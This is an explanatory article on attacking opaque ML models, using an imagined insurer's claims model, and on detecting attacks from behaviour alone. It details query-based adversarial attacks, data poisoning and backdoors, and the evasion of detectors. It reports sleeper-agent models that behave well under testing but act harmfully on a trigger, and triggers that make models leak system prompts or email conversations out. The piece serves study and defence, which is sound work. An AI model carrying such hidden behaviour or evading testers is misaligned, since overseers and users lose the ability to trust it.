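# Attacks on opaque AI models and their detection from behaviour alone

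## What an opaque model is and what its opacity gives an attacker

A machine-learning model is opaque when people can see its outputs but not the reasons for them. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. These weights, rather than rules written by a programmer, then determine what the model does with any new input. Banks, hospitals, courts and insurers use such models to sort people and paperwork, and anyone who stands to gain from the result has a motive to tamper with it. In 2004, spammers were already getting past learned mail filters by padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Whoever runs, buys or approves a model needs to know whether watching its behaviour would reveal an attack.

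A hypothetical insurer handles one million claims a day, each with a photograph of the damage and a short text by the claimant. A model from an outside supplier sorts every claim into "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a human assessor". The insurer can send the model a claim and read the answer, and it logs both, but it cannot inspect the model's inner workings.

### Two senses of opacity

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, 2018) makes the same distinction between incomprehensible models and secret ones. The two conditions often occur together but have different remedies.

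COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is opaque because its vendor keeps the formula private. It estimates whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model of three if-then rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts about equally well, so the difficulty of the task hardly justifies the tool's opacity. Open-weight models are opaque because of their complexity. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run them, but *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that the networks are so complicated that their internals remain hard to use. The same work observes that the most powerful generative models run on their owners' servers and answer only queries, so they are both secret and complex.

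The insurer's model is also opaque in both senses. A contract, a regulator or a court might compel the supplier to hand over the weights, but they would still be a few billion unreadable numbers. Having them would, however, allow tests that queries do not.

### Levels of access

Query access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to the way most people use Google Search or ChatGPT. The output may be a bare label or a text. Some suppliers also return probabilities, so the insurer might see "pay 0.93, refer 0.05, refuse 0.02". Weight access means having the parameters and being able to run and examine the model. Access to the training data is separate, since a contractor who labels photographs for the supplier may handle the data without having access to the weights.

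| Access | What it offers an attacker | What it offers a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or text only | Trying inputs and keeping those that work | Test sets, hand-made attacks, screening of requests and answers |
| Outputs with probabilities | Seeing whether each attempt came closer than the last | Spotting unusual confidence; measuring behaviour with less noise |
| Weights | Calculating which change to an input moves the output; with write access, altering the model | Running the same calculation first; examining the internals; further training |
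| Training data | Studying what shaped the model; with write access, planting examples | Looking for planted examples; tracing a fault to its source |

The defender's column largely follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adds that an outsider sending queries cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and so cannot tell which blocked a request. On the attacker's side, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes what an attacker knows from what an attacker can change. An attacker who can read the weights but not alter them cannot plant anything in the model, but can still mount much stronger attacks than one who can only send queries.

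Auditors usually call query access "black-box" and weight access "white-box". "Grey-box" falls between them, but its meaning varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the internals, including output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for the access of a firm that holds the logs, prompts and settings of a model it deploys but not the weights. The insurer would have grey-box access only under the second definition. If a supplier says its model passed a grey-box audit, the buyer needs to know which definition the auditor used.

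Professional examiners often have no more access than the insurer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Suppliers have some reason to limit access, because an outsider can infer details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues note.

The attacker and the defender may have different levels of access to the model. A fraudster who files claims can at most query the model, as the insurer can, and opacity hinders the fraudster too. Vassilev and colleagues still call attacks of this kind the most practical, because they need only the interface that every customer uses. The insurer is much worse off if the attacker worked for the supplier while the model was being trained, because that person had the data and weights that the insurer lacks.

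### Adversarial inputs and backdoors

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered so that an otherwise sound model gives the output the attacker wants. For example, a claimant might change the brightness of pixels in a photograph of a scratched door, too slightly for a human assessor to notice, so that the model outputs "pay" instead of "refuse".

A backdoor, often called a trojan, is a planted behaviour that stays dormant in a model until a trigger appears. The trigger may be a word, a pattern, a date, the length of the input or some other condition. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an early demonstration in which a small square on a stop sign made the model misread the sign. The model has to behave normally without the trigger, or ordinary testing would reveal the backdoor.

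Poisoning plants a behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data. Someone with access to the supplier's archive of old claims could paste a white square into the corner of some photographs and mark those claims "pay". A model trained on the archive could then pay any claim that carries the square. An attacker can also plant a behaviour by changing the model's weights or architecture directly, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme.

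Adversarial inputs and backdoors can both make a model give a wrong answer about an altered photograph. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) treats them as closely related because each adds a feature to the input that pushes the model towards a chosen output. An adversarial input exploits a flaw that training left unintentionally and that the attacker has to find, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that someone added deliberately and that can only be used by knowing a secret.

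*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the role of the secret with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The malicious supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to sell a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants which of the least significant bits of the loan amount to change so that the bank's model approves them. Only the holder of the key can use this backdoor, whereas anyone might find a natural flaw. How well the secret is protected depends on the backdoor's design, and a trigger such as a white square stops being secret once somebody sees it used.

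A defender can see the difference between adversarial and backdoor attacks in the queries the model receives. An adversarial perturbation usually fits one particular input, whereas one trigger can work on any input, as *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) explains. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) adds that an attacker without inside knowledge must work out the perturbation from the model's responses, which takes many queries, while a backdoor attacker knows the trigger beforehand. The insurer might therefore receive a long run of near-identical claims from a fraudster searching for a flaw, but a single claim from one who holds a trigger. However, the backdoor attacker must have interfered with the model before the insurer started using it.

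The boundary between planted and accidental weaknesses is not perfectly sharp. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up "natural trojans" by learning a wrong shortcut from their data, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted ones. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that installs nothing in the model. A wrapper around the deployed model transforms its inputs to trigger biases the model already has. From the outputs alone, the insurer could hardly tell an accidental weakness from a planted one.

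### Why the attacker has the easier task

The insurer must vouch for the model's behaviour on every input, because an attacker needs only one that works. Testing them all is impossible. Even a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 10^362,000 possible versions. Evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that query-only methods are unreliable for finding adversarial inputs and backdoors.

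Suppose the insurer draws 10,000 past claims at random, runs them through the model and finds no error. If the model fails on a share *p* of ordinary claims, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.0003. The insurer can then be fairly confident that fewer than three ordinary claims in 10,000 go wrong. But this applies only to claims drawn at random, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same objection to their bank's spot checks, which miss bad behaviour on inputs that are rare in normal business. A competent attacker will therefore choose a rare trigger.

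The insurer also cannot rely on a proof of security. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where some algorithms have formal proofs of security under stated conditions. They know of no comparable proofs for widely used learning algorithms, and most defences are supported only by their record so far.

Even with more testing, the insurer can check only whether an answer is correct, not whether the model reached it for a sound reason. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. It will label most photographs of cows correctly, and the error in its method stays hidden until a photograph shows a cow on a beach or someone exploits the association with grass. An explanation built from outside the model may not reveal its method either, because two models can agree on nearly every case and compute their answers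 differently. Rudin recounts how the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could have produced the same outputs.

One strength of queries, which Cen and Alur stress, is that the evidence is unambiguously about the system under test, since the auditor has watched it behave. If the insurer finds a photograph that flips "refuse" to "pay", the weakness exists, whatever is in the supplier's documents. Failing to find such a photograph is much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent.

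### How to measure attacks and detectors

Behavioural anomaly detection means flagging inputs, outputs or series of queries that depart from a baseline of normal behaviour, without examining the model's internals. To measure how well a detector works, the insurer needs cases it already knows to be attacks or harmless. For example, its staff could tamper with 200 claims, mix them with 10,000 harmless ones and count how many of each the detector flags. The insurer and these figures are invented.

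| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, and the model did what the attacker wanted | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Attacked, but the attack failed | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 120 of 200, or 60%. It depends on the attack and the model, not the detector. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The losses come from the 15 attacks that worked and went unnoticed, a number that none of the three rates gives by itself. Even a 1% false alarm rate would hold up about 10,000 honest claimants a day if the system handled a million requests daily.

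Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless claims. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless claim, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless claims score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the attack has the higher score in five of the six pairs, and the ROC-AUC is 0.83. ROC-AUC summarises all thresholds, including many that no insurer could use in practice.

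All of these rates also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the attack to evade it, so a detector that catches 90% of the staff's doctored claims may catch a smaller share of this attacker's.

### Where the insurer could look

The insurer can look for an attack before it accepts the model, at each request, and across requests. Before acceptance, it has time to probe the model for flaws and hidden triggers, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that suppliers update models silently, so the version it tested may not be the version it later uses. At each request, it can examine the photograph, the text and the answer, but with a million claims to process it has little time for each. Across requests, it can use stateful detection, which records queries and looks for patterns among them, such as forty photographs of the same dented door with slightly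 different pixels. An attacker who already knows a trigger needs only one query, so there is no such pattern to find.

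## How attackers find adversarial inputs by query alone

The insurer's model receives the photograph of the scratched door as a long list of brightness values, *x*. To get "pay" instead of "refuse", a fraudster has to find a change to *x* that raises the probability of "pay" as much as possible without altering any value by more than a small limit.

Someone who holds the weights can solve this almost directly. One backward pass through the network, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "pay" changes with each brightness value. The attacker moves each value slightly in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. Withholding the weights blocks this calculation, but researchers published several ways around this between 2016 and 2018. An attacker can calculate the gradient on a different model, estimate it from the target's probabilities,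 or search using labels alone.

Success rates for these attacks depend heavily on whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong answer. The fraudster's attack is targeted, because changing the model's answer from "refuse" to "refer to a human assessor" gains the fraudster little.

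### Transfer from a surrogate model

Adversarial inputs often work on models other than the one they were made for. An attacker can therefore craft one on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns and can inspect, and send only the finished input to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a remotely hosted neural network without knowing its structure or using its training data.

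Researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them and kept its internals hidden. The classifier labelled 94.97% of digits correctly. Acting as attackers, the researchers then queried it for labels on 150 other digit images and trained a surrogate model on the results. They found the directions in which the surrogate's outputs changed fastest, generated new images along those directions and queried the classifier again. After six rounds, the surrogate classified only 81.20% of digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images crafted using the surrogate. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, and used 6,400 labelled images in all, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images.

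These attacks were untargeted, and they changed pixels by up to 30% of the brightness range, which leaves a digit readable but would look odd in a photograph. The method also worked on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the images. The surrogates for those attacks used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every kind of model it examined except decision trees.

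The surrogate does not have to be a good copy of the target. In a test on traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that images made with a surrogate of 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those made with surrogates of 71.42% accuracy. The surrogate has to change its answers at roughly the same inputs as the target, but it can still get many ordinary cases wrong.

Targeted transfer attacks were much harder than untargeted ones in those years. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) repeated the surrogate attack on small colour photographs in ten classes, with the advantage that the surrogate had the same design as the target. The better of two versions succeeded 76.1% of the time when any error counted, but only 11.48% when the attacker had to obtain a chosen class. A fraudster who needed the answer "pay" therefore had good reason to query the target itself.

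### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

If the supplier returns probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient from outside. The attacker raises one brightness value by a small amount *h* and submits the photograph, then lowers the same value by *h* and submits it again. The slope for value number *i* is approximately

*ĝᵢ* = [ *f*(*x* + *h*·*eᵢ*) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*eᵢ*) ] / 2*h*

where *f* is the probability of "pay" and *eᵢ* stands for a change to value *i* alone. This is a two-sided finite difference. If brightening one value by 0.01 gives a probability of 0.0203 and darkening it by 0.01 gives 0.0199, the slope is 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02, so brightening helps slightly. *ZOO* takes its name from zeroth-order optimisation, which means improving a quantity by using only its measured values.

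The formula requires many queries when the attacker applies it to every value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 values. At two queries per value, a single step takes 301,056 queries. An attack of 100 steps would need about 30 million, which is as many as the insurer receives in a month.

Chen and colleagues sped up the search by updating 128 values at a time and by first searching among coarse changes, which have far fewer values to adjust. They tested this on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. With a cap equivalent to about 384,000 queries per photograph, 88.9% of their untargeted attacks succeeded. Targeted attacks could take many more queries. Making the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, a case they chose for its difficulty, took roughly 3.9 million.

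Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost further by changing all the values at once. Their method adds faint random noise to the whole photograph, subtracts the same noise from a second copy, and compares the two probabilities. With *n* random patterns *uⱼ* and noise of size *σ*, the estimate is

*ĝ* = (1 / 2*nσ*) · Σⱼ *uⱼ* · [ *f*(*x* + *σuⱼ*) − *f*(*x* − *σuⱼ*) ]

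Each pattern's weight in the sum is positive if the pattern raises the probability of "pay" and negative if it lowers it. Using fifty patterns takes 100 queries, while the full calculation takes about 3,000 times as many.

The estimate is very rough because 50 random directions can capture only a tiny part of a gradient with 150,528 components. But if *f* is close to linear over such small distances, a step along the estimate cannot lower *f*. Each direction contributes the square of its slope to the rate of improvement, and a square is never negative. The attacker needs more steps than with an exact gradient, so the total number of queries falls by less than the full factor of 3,000. Ilyas and colleagues report using two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods.

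The paper tested targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target classes and no pixel value changed by more than 5% of the brightness range. The last column below gives the cost at $2.40 per thousand queries, a price the paper quotes from Clarifai, an image recognition company.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
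| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When attackers saw less of the model's output, the attack took longer and needed more queries, but most attempts still succeeded. The figures for full and partial scores come from 1,000 photographs, and the label-only figure comes from 100.

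Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a varying number of labels and published no list of possible labels. They started with a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in a photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" among the labels throughout. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it showed that the method could work on an unfamiliar system whose scores were not probabilities.

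### Searching with labels alone

When a model returns only a label, the attacker can't measure how a small change affects the model's score. The fraudster could alter the scratched door in thousands of small ways, receive "refuse" each time, and not know which change came closest to working. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by starting with an input that already gets the label the attacker wants and moving it towards the original.

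In their boundary attack, the fraudster would begin with a photograph that already gets "pay", such as one of a wrecked car, and gradually move it towards the photograph of the scratched door. In each round, the fraudster moves the image randomly sideways, keeping its distance from the door photograph the same, and also moves it slightly closer. The fraudster keeps the new image only if the model still outputs "pay". The image travels along the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs labelled "pay" from all others. It ends up looking like the scratched door but stays just on the "pay" side.

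The attacker can also use the labels to judge how large the moves should be. The boundary is nearly flat over a short enough distance, so about half of the sideways moves should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the moves are too large.

On one ImageNet classifier, the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, took an average of 1.2 million queries to reach its smallest change. An attack that used the same classifier's weights needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The changes the boundary attack found were about as small as those from attacks with weight access.

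An attacker may be able to stop well before the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed. Brendel and colleagues show an attack turning a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. The two figures measure different things, because Ilyas and colleagues required every value to lie within 5% of the original, whereas the 10,000 queries mark the point at which one example became convincing.

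Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. These models were harder to fool than the research models, and some of the altered photographs had slightly noticeable noise. The examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it does.

The boundary attack also exposed a weakness in some defences. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make models robust, had reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by making the gradient vanish, but it left the decision boundary roughly where it was. The boundary attack does not use the gradient. On one of two distilled models, it found adversarial changes almost as small as those for the undistilled version, and on the other the changes were somewhat larger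 than for the undistilled version. A supplier's report that its model resists gradient-based attacks may therefore show only that the gradient is hard to use.

Later work has focused on reducing the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, reports that its label-only search significantly outperformed four earlier ones on six image classifiers.

### The trail of similar queries

Both kinds of search produce a long run of near-identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons for this. Each step changes the image only a little, and the attacker has to sample points close to the current image to learn which way to move next.

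At 100 queries per step, a fraudster who needed 115 steps would send the insurer 11,500 versions of a claim for the same door. That is little more than 1% of a day's claims, but no honest customer would send so many. The search takes little computing and is easy to recognise in a log if somebody compares the claims with one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still describes query-based attacks as effective but usually needing many queries, and notes that attackers have developed versions to evade similarity checks.

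The insurer can detect the fraudster's search only if the queries pass through its own system. If the supplier sells the same model to other customers, the fraudster could open an account with the supplier, run the whole search there, and file one finished claim with the insurer, whose log would then contain nothing unusual. Before relying on its own records, the insurer should ask whether anyone else can query the model and whether the supplier monitors those queries.

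Transfer attacks can avoid leaving a trail of queries. Training a surrogate on the target's answers takes thousands of queries, but the attacker only has to do it once and can then craft any number of photographs offline. An attacker who uses a public surrogate need not query the target at all before the attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their detector cannot catch such attacks.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

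Targeted transfer has become much more effective since the first experiments. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten commercial multimodal models, which take both images and text. They used freely available surrogate models to alter each photograph so that the target would describe it as a different, chosen scene, and sent the targets no queries while doing so. On average, 77.1% of the photographs succeeded, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods that used the same surrogates.

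Success depended on how much the attacker could change the photograph. On six of the models, the rate was 81.4% when each pixel value could move by about 6% of the brightness range, and 47.7% when the limit was half that. It also depended on how success was defined. A language model scored the similarity between the target's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen scene, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.8 to two older methods and found success rates of at most 0.1% on six commercial models. Those methods were already weaker, so the newer attack's rate would not necessarily fall as low at that threshold. Still, a buyer cannot meaningfully compare two success rates without checking the thresholds.

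Another experiment by Nie and colleagues is more relevant to the insurer because it involved a fixed decision rather than a free description. They asked models whether photographs contained unsafe material. After the attack, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect it either. In the tests that used descriptions, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 70% with a high level of reasoning. The researchers were measuring their own attack, so independent replication would make these results more convincing.

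Transfer works best when the surrogate and the target process images in similar ways. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied altered images that mislead AI shopping agents about prices. Images crafted on a single surrogate fooled GPT-4o in 13% to 16% of cases. Using two surrogates raised the rate to 41%, but adding more raised it only to 45%. The attack also succeeded 82% of the time against the image encoder it was designed around (the component that turns a picture into numbers), but only 39% to 52% of the time against three others. The paper presents these rounded figures as preliminary, but they suggest it would be useful for the insurer to ask its supplier which public components the model contains, since a fraudster can download the same ones.

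Text is harder to attack in this way because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with a different one. Attacks still transfer between language models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its strongest method got past the safeguards of GPT-4.1 in 46.67% of attempts and those of GPT-5 in 18.67%. GPT-5 was vulnerable to this method even though every earlier method tested on it scored zero.

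## How hidden triggers get into a model and why ordinary tests miss them

Someone who can tamper with the model before the insurer buys it can plant a trigger instead of searching for a flaw. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a planted trigger can leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

### How a model learns a trigger

Gu and colleagues started with a small network that recognised handwritten digits. They copied some of its training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training data. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false labels. In every case the retrained network gave the false label to at least 99.9% of digits with the bright pixel, while its error rate on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

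The reason accuracy hardly changes is easier to see in a simpler model. Suppose the model scores each label by multiplying every brightness value by a weight and adding up the products. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner pixel is dark in every ordinary image, so its value there is 0 and its weight adds nothing to the score. Training can therefore make that weight as large as the marked images require without changing the scores of ordinary images. A neural network is more complicated, but the researchers found a similar separation inside theirs. In a larger network for road signs, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present.

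The attacker has two aims. Let *F*ᵇ be the backdoored model, *F*ᶜ the model that honest training would have produced, and *a*\* the lowest accuracy the buyer will accept.

- Unchanged behaviour without the trigger: the accuracy of *F*ᵇ on the buyer's test data is at least *a*\*.
- Chosen behaviour with the trigger: for every input *x* that contains it, *F*ᵇ(*x*) is the label the attacker wants, and differs from *F*ᶜ(*x*).

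An acceptance test on ordinary inputs, however large, checks only whether the model is accurate on those inputs. For some trigger designs, there is a mathematical proof that no practical number of queries will reveal the trigger.

A backdoored model can meet a buyer's overall accuracy requirement even if it performs much worse on one class of input. Gu and colleagues trained three road-sign models to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker was present, and each did so more than 90% of the time. The model triggered by a bomb sticker averaged 87.1% accuracy on signs without stickers, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. Its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3%. A buyer who had a model without a backdoor for comparison might have noticed the drop, but one who required only 85% overall accuracy would have accepted the backdoored model.

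### Points of entry

For the digit attack, the smallest poisoned share that Gu and colleagues report is 10% of the training data. That much tampering is more practical for a malicious supplier than for an outsider. But outsiders can attack in other ways, because a supplier rarely controls everything that goes into its model.

Much of the training data for language models comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training collection. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that fits a general model to a task, uses smaller collections that often come from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate a contractor, though Souly and colleagues say the feasibility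 of this is less well studied. The insurer's archive of old claims would be fine-tuning data.

A supplier may also download a base model that is already backdoored. Gu and colleagues took a model with a trigger for US road signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. Its accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from a backdoor-free base. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the backdoor-free model. Retraining on clean images had greatly weakened the backdoor but had not removed it.

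Someone with write access to the weights can edit them directly. In the same experiment, the researchers multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by 20 before handing over the base model. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean ones to 68.3%. Such an edit does not change the training data, so a supplier's careful record of its data sources would not expose it.

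The last point of entry is the chip that runs the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks by a dishonest designer or manufacturer of the specialised chips used in phones, cars and other devices. It excludes general-purpose processors in data centres, so the attack would concern the insurer only if the supplier ran the model on custom hardware.

### How many poisoned documents suffice

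Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that 250 documents were enough for a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1% of that model's data would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

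The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

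The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

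Reading a sample of the data would hardly help at these proportions. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would hold about 155 million documents. A supplier who inspected 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of drawing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

The team chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training. They also taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could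 fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service.

The researchers also tried phrases that resembled the trigger without matching it. The models mostly behaved normally in response, so a tester who came close to the right phrase might see no sign of the trigger.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by an AI agent in a particular setting, requires more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. Their result makes poisoning look much easier than before, but they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model.

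### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence on survival comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which deliberately trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all three methods used:

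- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behaviour and trains the model against it

In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. They then behaved well on the testers' inputs but still behaved harmfully when the real trigger appeared, so the training made them look safer than they were.

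Training corrects a model only where its answers differ from the desired ones. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, the backdoored model already gives acceptable answers there, so the training does little to change the weights that implement the backdoor. Those weights may still drift as the rest of the model changes. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

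The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* found that they survived more often in larger models, but it did not plant them during the first stage of training. Another experiment planted them at that stage and found that they survived, but it tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters. A supplier's statement that it fine-tuned a base model on its own clean data therefore offers only a little reassurance.

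### A trigger in the length of the text

Many defences for language models look for something odd in the input, such as a rare word or an invisible character. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the text can be ordinary.

A language model receives each token's position as well as its identity, because without the order it could not distinguish "the van hit the car" from "the car hit the van". These positions also indicate the length of the text, and training can tie a behaviour to that length. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by artificially increasing the distances between token positions in short texts. When they tripled the distances, the backdoor fired every time, although the words were the same.

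The researchers fine-tuned four small open-weight models to sort news by topic. They tested triggers that required a minimum length, a length within a range, or an exact length. All had success rates above 96%, and one model's accuracy on other inputs fell only from 91.68% to 91.01%. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.43%. A model without the backdoor would have given the attacker's chosen topic about 25% of the time, so the gain is smaller than the raw figure suggests, but still large.

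The same trigger could produce more damaging behaviour. In one test, a model revealed its system prompt, the confidential instructions an operator gives it, once the input was long enough. The trigger length was 64 tokens, and the leak rate rose from 15% at 60 tokens to 100% at 67. In another test, the trigger was the length of the whole conversation, which an innocent user would reach by continuing to chat. The model then issued a command to email the conversation to an outside address. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700, although the longer group included only 32 trials.

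Wen and colleagues tested three detectors:

- ONION deletes words that seem improbable in their context. Even its most aggressive setting left the attack succeeding 90.5% of the time, and the small drop came from deletions that happened to make some texts too short.
- BAIT queries the model in search of an output that it produces suspiciously readily. It flagged none of the backdoored models.
- STRIP mixes the input with unrelated texts and checks whether the answer stays the same when it ought to vary. It worked on longer inputs and failed on short ones.

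STRIP partly succeeded by accident, because the trigger was a length of at least 90 tokens and each mixture added about 60. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens crossed the threshold, so the entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens mostly stayed below the threshold, and the entropies were nearly equal, at 1.04 and 0.98, so a tester using short texts would have passed the model.

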